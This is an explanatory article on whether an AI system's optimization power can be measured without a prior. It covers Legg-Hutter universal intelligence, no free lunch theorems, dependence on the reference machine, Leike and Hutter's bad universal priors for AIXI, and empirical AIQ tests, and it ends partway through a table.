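# Can an AI system's optimization power be measured without a prior?

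## What optimization power means and where a prior enters

Optimization power is a system's ability to steer toward outcomes that rank higher under some goal. A strong chess program has a lot of it in chess, because it can bring about a win even though the game could go in an enormous number of ways. The idea comes from writing on the risks of advanced AI, where it often replaces the vaguer word "intelligence". Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, described an optimization process as one that selects some possible futures over others according to a criterion. The entry *Optimization* (2026) in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, gives a practical sign of such a process in chess, where an opponent of Magnus Carlsen can predict who will win far more easily than Carlsen's next move.

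Putting a number on this ability would be scientifically interesting. It would also be practically useful, since some laws and company policies impose duties on developers once a model reaches a stated level of capability. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky linked the ability to danger in *Optimization* (2008), writing that a system that can only weakly steer the future can neither help nor harm humanity much. But every known numerical measure seems to depend on something the measurer chooses beforehand, and a different choice can give a different answer.

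Dovetail, a research group, states in *Defining optimization* that there is currently no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) proposed defining it as a physical system that tends toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed along the way. The definition in terms of steering and goals is broader, and most of the proposed measures fit it.

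### Systems, environments and goals

Much of the formal work uses a set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a careful version, in which a system and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the system responds with an action. A policy is the rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after every possible history of this exchange. An environment is the corresponding rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Both rules specify only outward behavior, so a policy could describe a neural network or a person pressing buttons.

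Their example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time and the other two results a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, that policy earns only 0.18 per round on average, while guessing 2 earns 0.81. A policy that counts the heads and adapts will do slightly worse than always guessing 1 in the fair game, because of mistaken switches early on, but much better in the biased game. Which policy is better overall depends on how much weight each version of the game gets.

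The reward specifies the goal. A tester cannot explain a task in words to a dog or an arbitrary machine, so Legg and Hutter have the environment signal how well the system is doing, much as an animal trainer does with treats. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also argues for an external reward, because a system that supplied its own could score well simply by assigning high values to everything.

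The alternative is to infer a system's goal from its behavior. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that without a narrow enough prior over possible preferences, an observer could explain any behavior as the successful pursuit of something. Using rewards from the environment avoids this inference, but each environment then has its own goal, so whoever decides how much each environment counts also decides how much its goal counts.

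### Knowledge, speed and resources

Knowledge is one of several things that contribute to optimization power and are easily confused with it. A program that forecasts the weather perfectly but cannot act on anything has knowledge but no optimization power. Ignorance, though, can make an available option worthless. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) illustrates this with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to credit a buyer with the power to win, because the buyer can't tell which ticket it is. The paper therefore defines a variant of its measure of power that considers the policies an agent would actually come up with instead of the best ones that exist, and a measure of optimization power needs the same restriction.

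Speed is harder to separate out. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and earns 1.0 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles, the fast agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at cycle 1,000.

The standard remedy is to discount later rewards by a constant factor per cycle, but someone still has to choose the factor. At a factor of 0.95, an agent plans about 20 cycles ahead, and the fast agent scores much higher. The explorer scores higher only when the factor exceeds roughly 0.998, which corresponds to a horizon of some 600 cycles. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without a free parameter, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then fixes the balance between early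 and late reward, just as it fixes the goal.

Resources raise a similar problem. One commenter on *Optimization* said that they might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but probably only a litter on a desert island. Another observed that if nobody counts the number of trials, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky responds by distinguishing optimization power, which is the result achieved, from intelligence, which is that result divided by the resources used. On this view evolution is powerful but stupid, because it uses vastly more time and material than human engineers do. Other definitions of intelligence already include efficiency. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes Ray Kurzweil's, which is about the optimal use of limited resources, including time.

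For a fair comparison, then, the measurer has to say what tools, time and computing budget each system gets. (The term also has a second use, which causes confusion. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues speak of the optimization power that a training process "must put in" to find a good model. That is effort spent on a search, where the sense used here is the strength of the steering that results.)

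### Two systems, two environments

A prior is a weighting over environments, outcomes or tasks that the measurer fixes before measuring the system. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities a person assigns before seeing the data. The measurer's prior is easy to confuse with the probabilities within a particular environment, such as the even odds of a fair coin, and with the system's own expectations about the world, which it uses to pick its actions.

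Suppose system X scores 0.9 in environment A and 0.2 in environment B, while system Y scores 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. We can combine each system's scores into one number by giving A a weight w between 0 and 1 and B a weight of 1 − w. X then scores 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w, and Y scores 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.2w. X scores higher than Y when w is greater than 4/9.

| Weight on A | Score of X | Score of Y | Ahead |
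|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.38 | 0.55 | Y |
| 1/3 | 0.43 | 0.53 | Y |
| 4/9 | 0.51 | 0.51 | tie |
| 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | X |
| 3/4 | 0.73 | 0.45 | X |

Nothing about X or Y changes from row to row. More testing would not help either, because all four scores are already known exactly.

Even equal weights depend on how the measurer chooses to divide the world into cases. With A and B as the only environments, equal weights put X ahead. If the measurer lists two slightly different versions of B separately, A's weight falls from a half to a third and Y takes the lead. With infinitely many environments, equal weighting is impossible, as Legg and Hutter note, because no uniform distribution over an infinite list exists, so some environments have to count for more than others.

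A measure is prior-free if it ranks systems without using a weighting that could reasonably have been chosen differently. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as reasonable. If two systems will only ever play the game with fair coins, there is only one environment, so ranking them by average winnings requires no prior. It is harder to classify a measure that weights many environments in a way its defenders consider the only sensible one. If they are right, the measure would count as prior-free even though it contains weights.

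### Same number, same ranking or same verdict

How much the choice of prior undermines the measure depends on what people want from it. The strictest requirement is that a system gets the same number under every reasonable prior. A weaker one is that the ranking of systems stays the same. Someone who only has to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold needs only that decision to stay the same, which is weaker still.

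The scores of X and Y depend on the weights, since X can score anything from 0.2 to 0.9 and Y anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Their ranking depends on the weights too. Whether the weights affect a verdict about reaching a threshold depends on where the threshold is. If it is 0.3, Y reaches it whatever the weights, while X reaches it only if A gets a weight of at least 1/7. If it is 0.7, Y always falls short. A weighted average always lies between a system's worst and best scores, so the weights can't change the verdict when the threshold is outside that range.

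Even when a system ranks first under every weighting, whether it crosses a threshold can depend on the weighting. Suppose a third system, Z, scores 0.95 in A and 0.7 in B. It beats both X and Y in each environment, so it ranks first under any weighting. But if the threshold is 0.8, Z reaches it only when A gets a weight of at least 0.4.

People who test humans have mostly settled for the weaker demands. In *General capability*, an essay on scales for AI progress, Lewis (2026) points out that scores of 6 and 4 out of 10 suggest which student is better at maths, but not that the student is 50% better. Lewis also observes that people use exam scores only to rank students in a cohort or to decide who passes. Lewis is mainly concerned with the units of measurement, which can mislead even when everyone agrees on the test. This is a separate difficulty from the problem of weights, and adds to it.

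### Where the choice enters

In the example, the choice was how to weight environments. Measures proposed for real systems involve such a choice at four different places, including some where it is much harder to see.

A prior can enter through the weighting of environments, which is part of the measure's formula. The best-known example is Legg-Hutter intelligence, which adds up a policy's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) writes this measure with an explicit prior w, and *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) calls the weighting an "a priori distribution".

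**The baseline for outcomes.** Another family of measures is based on how improbable a result would have been without the system. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky names two inputs, a preference ordering and a measure over the space of outcomes. The improbability is relative to "some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". Suppose a program plans a delivery route so short that only one random route in a million would match it, but an experienced dispatcher might match it on every second attempt. The program then scores much higher if the baseline is random routes than if it is the dispatcher's routes. Changing the baseline changes the scores of two programs planning the same deliveries but cannot reverse their order, since the shorter route is always at least as hard to match. It can reverse the order of programs doing different jobs.

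**The selection of test tasks.** A practical test has a finite list of tasks, and every task left off the list gets a weight of zero. Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than by their other senses, so a test built around sight underestimates their ability to learn. Human cultures also differ in which abilities they emphasize, and Legg and Hutter call the problem of weighting performance in different areas "fundamental". In AI, the tests also change along with the systems. Lewis points out that benchmark designers tune them, at least implicitly, to whatever separates current and near-future models.

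**The text on which prediction is scored.** Language models are first trained to predict text, and log-perplexity, their average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word), measures how well they do it. It measures knowledge more directly than steering, but it is now a candidate measure of general capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed it as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), describing the plan as one in which labs adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior.

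Someone has to choose the text used to score a model, even though this method seems to need no list of environments and no baseline. A model trained heavily on code will look better on a sample full of code than on one full of novels. OpenAI's figure of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 applies to its "current main evaluation dataset", according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Anthropic uses different data and units, and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights.

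The choice of text may matter less than this suggests. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how fast openly downloadable models gain general capability when their perplexity stays fixed. The estimate was not sensitive to whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or miscellaneous training data. But it describes a trend across many models, and two particular models might still change order if the text changed.

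## The case for one universal weighting of environments

If a measure has to weight environments, the obvious response is to look for a weighting that nobody could reasonably reject. Equal weights can make every system score the same, even though they seem neutral. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead give simpler environments more weight, and the problems with equal weights are a large part of the case for doing so.

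### Why equal weights fail

Two closed boxes, a and b, may each hold a prize, so there are four possible arrangements. One searcher always opens a first, and another always opens b first.

| Prize in a | Prize in b | Prizes in first box, opening a | Prizes in first box, opening b |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1/2** | **1/2** |

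With equal weights on the four arrangements, the two searchers tie, and a searcher who looks in one box learns nothing about the other. If a holds a prize, two arrangements are left, and b holds a prize in one of them, so the chance that b holds a prize is still one half.

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem for finite search problems. If every function that assigns values to the options gets equal weight, all search methods perform equally well on average, as long as they never check the same option twice. For example, Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that when the goal is to find low values, a method that heads downhill does no better on average than one that heads uphill. A measure of search ability that used these weights would be useless, because the best optimization software would tie with random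 guessing.

Learning from examples has the same problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, show that if all ways of labelling a set of items are equally likely, every algorithm mislabels the same share of unseen items on average, which is half when there are two labels. They point out that under this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say the assumption "seems absurd when applied to any real world situations".

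Wolpert uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and doesn't defend them as a description of the world. His main conclusion is that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it faces, so someone who prefers one method has to argue for a distribution that favors it.

Unequal weights alone are not enough to break the tie between searchers. In the box example, the searchers would still tie if we doubled the weight of the two arrangements in which both boxes are alike. Their scores would differ only if "prize in a only" and "prize in b only" had different weights. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, in general, all methods tie under every performance measure if and only if each function has the same weight as every function that assigns the same values to the options in a different order. They also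 argue that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to contain all these reorderings. A useful weighting therefore has to favor some arrangements over their reorderings, and the measurer needs a reason for preferring them.

### Simplicity as a reason

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter observe that 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, so a preference for simplicity is already part of what these tests measure as intelligence.

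To use this preference in a formula, we need a number for simplicity. The standard choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. The program is written for a particular computer or language, called the reference machine. This machine must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer. Lattimore and Hutter contrast a string of a million ones, which a very short program can print, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably need a program about a million bits long.

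Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Equal weighting therefore puts almost all the weight on objects with no pattern to find. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), such objects are extremely uncommon in practice. The paper argues that real learning problems share much of their structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

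An object of complexity K has a weight of 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives what may be the best argument for this rule. Suppose a computer program generated the problem, and we have no idea which one. We could represent our ignorance by tossing a coin for each bit of the program. A particular 10-bit program then comes up with probability 1 in 2¹⁰, and a particular 30-bit program with probability 1 in 2³⁰. Adding up the probabilities of all the programs that produce the same problem gives roughly 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the problem's complexity. In this sense the rule treats programs evenly, and it gives simple problems more weight because they have short programs.

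### The Legg-Hutter formula

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. It represents the policy's ability to achieve goals, and it lies between 0 and 1 because each environment's total reward is capped at 1.

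The set E, which stands for the wide range of environments, contains every environment that meets this limit on reward and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. Legg and Hutter exclude environments that no computer can simulate, partly because nobody could run a test in one. They add that no known law of physics falls outside the set.

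K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ. Only strings have a Kolmogorov complexity, so Legg and Hutter number all the environments in a list and use the complexity of each environment's number. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits then gets about a million times as much weight as one with 30 bits. The weights of the infinitely many environments add up to no more than 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

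The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low. It plays chess superbly, but chess gets little weight because its rules take a fairly long program, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns anywhere else. An agent that records which actions have earned rewards after which observations would beat it, and one with a longer memory would do better still. For example, one very simple environment rewards an action only if it differs from the previous action, so an agent has to remember what it did last. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI scores highest. It weights every computable environment by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can calculate K for every input. Legg and Hutter were unsure how a human would do, since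 much of the brain is specialized for the human senses.

Complexity here is different from difficulty. An environment with a very intricate structure would still be easy if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity so that agents that prefer simple explanations of what they observe do well on average.

### What a change of reference machine can alter

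The formula needs a reference machine, and there are infinitely many to choose from. The invariance theorem is the main defense against the charge that this choice makes the formula arbitrary. If machines 1 and 2 are both universal, some program q makes machine 2 imitate machine 1. Putting q in front of an object's shortest program on machine 1 gives a program that produces the same object on machine 2. So the object's complexity on machine 2 is at most its complexity on machine 1 plus the length of q. The same argument works in the other direction with another imitation program. If c is the length of the longer imitation program, then for every object the two complexities differ by at most c bits.

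Because c is the same for every object, changing the universal machine can't reverse the order of two objects whose complexities differ by much more than c. If c is 100 bits, for example, the change can't make a million coin tosses simpler than a million ones. It also can't remove a computable environment from the measure.

It constrains the weights much less tightly, because the complexity is in the exponent. When c is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. If one environment gains that much while another loses as much, their ratio changes by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. These are upper limits, and two similar languages might differ far less. But most of the total weight belongs to environments with short programs, and for them 100 bits could be several times their whole complexity. Lattimore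 and Hutter similarly find that the choice of machine can matter a fair amount for short strings. They expect this effect to disappear for problems with more than about 1,000 items, as long as the machine is a natural one.

A ranking can change with far less than 100 bits. In the earlier example, system X led when environments A and B had equal weights, and Y led when A's share fell to a third. A and B have equal weights if their programs are equally long. If a new reference machine makes A's program one bit longer than B's, A gets half of B's weight, or a third of the total, so Y leads.

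Legg and Hutter call their measure unbiased because it is based on computation, which seems to be more fundamental than the culture and values reflected in human intelligence tests. Every general model of computation proposed so far has turned out to have the same power, so a measure based on computation doesn't favor a particular culture or species. But they say that they "have not entirely removed the problem", since the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They suggest allowing only simple machines, and they expect the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent systems. They add that attempts to identify the simplest machine had not produced an elegant solution. Hibbard, and later Leike and Hutter, argued that this dependence on the reference machine is much more damaging than Legg and Hutter suggest.

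Wolpert has a more basic objection to using simplicity as an answer to the no free lunch theorems. Papers that do so, he writes, assume a prior that explicitly prefers short programs and then find that some algorithms do better under that prior. This is entirely consistent with his theorems. He is right about the logic, but it doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, who say openly that their weights are unequal. Their measure would count as prior-free only if no other weighting were reasonable, and Occam's razor doesn't establish that. It favors short descriptions but doesn't specify the language. (François Chollet's alternative gives up on universality and measures ability relative to a chosen range of tasks.)

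### How much simplicity buys

Even if we accept the simplicity weighting, it gives good search methods only a limited advantage. Everitt and colleagues prove that some methods beat others under it once the number of options is large enough, but also that, for every method, the expected number of checks needed to find the best option grows in proportion to the number of options.

The trouble comes from problems that are simple to describe but hard to solve. Suppose that one option out of a million has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0. A program for this function only has to give the position of the 1, which takes about 20 bits. But checking an option almost always returns 0 and gives no clue about where to look next, so every method needs about 500,000 checks on average. The combined weight of these "needle in a haystack" functions never falls below some fixed share of the total,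 however many options there are. That share and the other constants in the proofs may be tiny, so the result is mostly of theoretical interest, and methods can still differ a lot in practice. One constant is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a search method that takes 100 bits to describe.

Lattimore and Hutter call their basic guarantee for learning from examples "extremely weak". They get much better results for an idealized method that picks the simplest rule consistent with its training examples, provided that the examples are well chosen. In one illustration, the correct label for each of the 16 four-bit strings is its first bit. If the method is trained on only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is that every label is 0, so it mislabels the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings it is trained on, it will probably find the right rule.

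### A practical test

Since nobody can compute Υ, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates it by sampling. Legg and Veness generated random programs, treated each as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. They didn't need explicit weights, because short programs come up more often in the sampling. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

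Legg and Veness used BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program receives the agent's recent actions, runs for at most 1,000 steps and outputs a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. They discarded programs that ran too long, never read an input or never wrote an output. They ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

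They tested six kinds of agent, using 10,000 sampled programs for each except the last, which was much slower to run. In the main test, with 100,000 cycles per program, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which picks its actions by chance.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation.
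4. Q(λ), a more general version of the same method.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI.

With fewer cycles, MC-AIXI lost its lead, while the others kept their order. MC-AIXI seems to learn slowly but perform better in the end. The ranking therefore depended on the length of the test as well as on the environments.

Legg and Veness then modified the reference machine. They tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols on the program's tape instead of the five used in the main test. They also lengthened the observations, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation in the output, and raised the limit on computing steps. Agents took longer to learn when there were more possible actions and observations, but the results were otherwise similar.

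This is encouraging, but these variants are all versions of BF. Legg and Veness explain why a different language might matter more. A machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog, a language for logic, would give more weight to environments with logical rules. Legg and Veness describe their evidence as "one data point", though they take some hope from BF being the first and only machine they tried. The result is also early and comes from small learning algorithms that have little in common with current AI systems.

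### Later tests

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated Legg and Veness's experiment. The four simpler learning agents scored much as they had before, but MC-AIXI's scores differed. Changing the set of observations again made no qualitative difference, but changing the set of actions seemed to have some effect, contrary to the original finding. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, applied the test to a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

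José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which is older than the Legg-Hutter formula, uses simplicity differently. People or machines complete sequences such as a, d, g, j, and the test includes only sequences with one continuation that is clearly simpler than the rest. Legg and Hutter note that this makes the choice of reference machine matter less. But the test measures only prediction, since the test-taker never acts on anything. A related experiment used small interactive environments with random structure instead of samples from a universal language. Legg and Veness report that humans did no better there than simple Q-learning, and they suspect that such environments suit algorithms better than people.

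Other choices can enter a measure even when the theory behind it is about simplicity. For example, *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, gave language models from 2024 and early 2025 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. A correct formula that captures a pattern gets full weight, a list of the positions of the ones gets a tenth, and printing the sequence gets a hundredth. The score also depends on how far the answer compresses the sequence. The researchers' own method scores a perfect 1 by design. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042, and Claude 3.5 scored 0.033.

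The order of those two models depends on the weights for different kinds of answer. All of GPT-4.5's answers were lists of positions. Claude 3.5 got 80% of the sequences wrong but found a genuine formula for 6% of them. If lists of positions counted for a hundredth instead of a tenth, GPT-4.5 would score about 0.004 and Claude 3.5 about 0.028. Language models' scores were also much higher when the test included sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorization, and they based their main ranking on binary sequences alone.

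## Whether any reference machine can be singled out

Legg and Hutter accepted that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, and they suggested allowing only simple machines. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the measure needs some restriction of this kind. Without one, for any environment there is a universal machine on which that environment alone determines nearly all of every agent's score.

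### A machine built around one environment

Hibbard starts with an ordinary universal machine and a chosen environment, which could be chess against a particular opponent. The new machine treats programs as follows:

- The one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment.
- A program that starts with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, produces nothing.
- A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs the rest of its code on the ordinary machine.

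The new machine is still universal, because it can run any of the old machine's programs with enough zeros in front. But the chosen environment now has a one-bit program, which gives it a weight of 1/2, while all the other environments together weigh less than 2⁻ⁿ, or less than 0.008 when n = 7. If the chosen environment is chess, an agent that always wins scores at least 0.5, and one that always loses scores less than 0.008, even if it excels at everything else. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter expected to score very low, would outscore a far more general learner that plays clearly worse chess.

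Part of the problem remains on ordinary machines. Hibbard points out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score. A few lucky early choices in simple environments can therefore count for more than skill in difficult ones. Hibbard also doubts that Occam's razor applies here at all. When an agent looks for an explanation of what it has seen, programs are answers, and shorter answers are better. In a test, programs are questions, and since longer ones are harder, they should arguably count for more. (With infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, though, the weights have to shrink eventually.)

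### AIXI

The most thorough criticism comes partly from Hutter, who co-invented the measure. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined how the choice of reference machine affects AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, and called their results "entirely negative".

In their terms, a universal prior is any weighting that gives every computable environment more than zero weight, with a total of at most 1. We can picture it as a lottery that draws an environment according to the weights and puts the agent into it without revealing which one it is. A policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its expected reward in this lottery, and AIXI is the policy that makes this expected reward as high as possible. In each cycle, AIXI does the following:

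1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so environments that made the history so far improbable lose weight.
2. For each possible action, it calculates the expected future reward, averaged over all environments with the updated weights. The calculation assumes that it will also choose its later actions in the best way.
3. It takes the action with the highest average. If several actions tie, it can take any of them.

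AIXI therefore gets the top score by definition, but only if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI. Someone could define AIXI with one reference machine and score it with another.

Leike and Hutter rely mainly on the fact that any universal prior remains universal after most of its weight is moved to a single environment. For example, multiplying all the weights by 0.01 and adding the remaining 0.99 to one environment's weight still leaves every environment with some weight, and the new prior corresponds to some universal machine. Universality only requires that no weight is zero, which puts almost no limit on how lopsided the weights can be.

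### Heaven and hell

AIXI has only its prior to guide its first action, so we can work out in principle what that action will be. Call it a. Leike and Hutter define an environment in which taking a first leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever. They discount later rewards and scale the total so that heaven has a value of 1.

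Now mix this environment into AIXI's own prior with a weight of 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, and keep the old prior with a weight of ε. With ε = 0.01, the scores are:

- AIXI: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (at most 1), which is at most 0.01.
- Any policy that starts with a different action: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (at least 0), which is at least 0.99.

The second policy could take one arbitrary action and do nothing afterward. It would still score at least 0.99, while an agent that reasons perfectly from its own prior scores almost nothing. If we had built AIXI on the new prior, it would have avoided a and also scored at least 0.99. So AIXI fails here only because its prior differs from the measure's prior, and it has no warning before the mistake and no way to recover afterward. Hibbard had already sketched a similar case, in which the environment contains a table of AIXI's possible behavior over its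 first n steps and rewards a rival instead.

### The dogmatic prior

The heaven-and-hell environment favors every policy that avoids one particular first action. Leike and Hutter also construct a "dogmatic" prior that favors one policy at every step. This can be any computable policy, including "do nothing".

For this they define an environment that behaves exactly like the original lottery as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from it, the reward is 0 forever. They mix this environment with the original lottery in the proportion 1 to ε, so for ε = 0.01 the shares are about 0.99 and 0.0099. An AIXI built on this prior then faces the following choice:

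- **Follow the policy.** Both parts of the mixture promise the same reward, namely whatever the original lottery promises to an agent that follows the policy.
- **Depart from it.** The dogmatic environment promises 0, and the original lottery promises at most 1. The expected reward is therefore at most 0.0099.

AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. Experience cannot correct this. While AIXI obeys, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. AIXI could learn that the threat is empty only by departing from the policy, which it considers too dangerous.

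A dogmatic prior can make AIXI behave absurdly. Suppose the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly and earns 1 for each correct prediction. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. When choosing between several slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any one that pays out something on average, even if another pays more.

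The result for the intelligence measure follows quickly. AIXI has the top score under its own prior. If ε is small enough, AIXI copies the chosen policy for so long that discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. The chosen policy must then have almost the same score as AIXI. So for any computable policy and any margin, however small, there is a universal prior under which that policy comes within the margin of the highest possible score. "Do nothing" can be very nearly the most intelligent policy there is. (The highest possible score may itself be low under such a prior, so this is a claim about ranking.)

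There is even a universal prior under which all policies tie. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and cares only about its first m cycles. On Leike and Hutter's machine, the first m bits of every program act as a key, and the machine reverses the agent's action wherever the key has a 1 before passing it to the environment. All keys are equally likely, so the environment in effect receives coin tosses, whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weighted environments by simplicity partly to avoid the ties that equal weights produce, and this machine produces them again. It does so only for a fixed m, and the proof no longer works if the agent's lifetime gets longer while the machine stays the same.

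### Why prediction suffers less

Changing the reference machine does much less harm in Solomonoff induction, which uses a universal prior to predict sequences. If a computable rule generates a sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. By the invariance theorem, a new machine changes this complexity by at most a constant, so it adds only a bounded number of errors.

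Predictors have an advantage over agents because they see the correct answer after every guess, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's trouble to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, so it may never gather the evidence that would correct the prior. They note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then can't deter it.

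A bounded number of errors can still be enormous. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string of a million coin tosses. A natural machine that runs random programs will print this string with probability about 2^(-1,000,000). But someone can build a universal machine that prints the string whenever the program starts with a 0 and runs the natural machine when it starts with a 1. This new machine prints the string with probability at least a half.

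The guarantee is also weaker for predictors that only approximate the ideal, as any real system must. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose log-loss, averaged over the prior, is at most η bits worse than the ideal predictor's. The ideal predictor's total squared error in an environment of complexity K is at most proportional to K. The approximate predictor's error can include a further term proportional to η × 2ᴷ, and Li and Teng prove that the error can be this large in infinitely many environments. If changing the reference machine makes an environment ten bits more complex, this term can grow about a thousandfold for the same η.

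Averages over many environments are more robust. When environments are weighted by the prior that the predictor was trained on, the extra error is only proportional to η. Li and Teng also show that if the weights change, but none grows by more than a factor of C, the average error is at most proportional to log C + Cη. For two machines that can imitate each other with c extra bits, C is roughly 2ᶜ. The guarantee therefore still holds after a change of machine, but it weakens exponentially as c grows.

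### Small machines and short translations

One way to exclude rigged machines is to limit their size. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest internal states (the conditions that determine which rule it applies next). This would settle the choice only once someone had fixed the number of symbols and tapes, because a machine with more of either can often do the same work with fewer states.

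Another proposal, which goes back to Hutter, is to compare a candidate machine with a trusted reference machine. The candidate is acceptable if a short program translates from one to the other, ideally in both directions. A machine on which complicated and unusual environments have very short programs should then fail. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the translation lengths for two of their own rigged machines. In the table, U is the trusted machine, m is the agent's lifetime in cycles, π is the policy that the dogmatic prior enforces, and K is complexity measured on U.

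| Rigged machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
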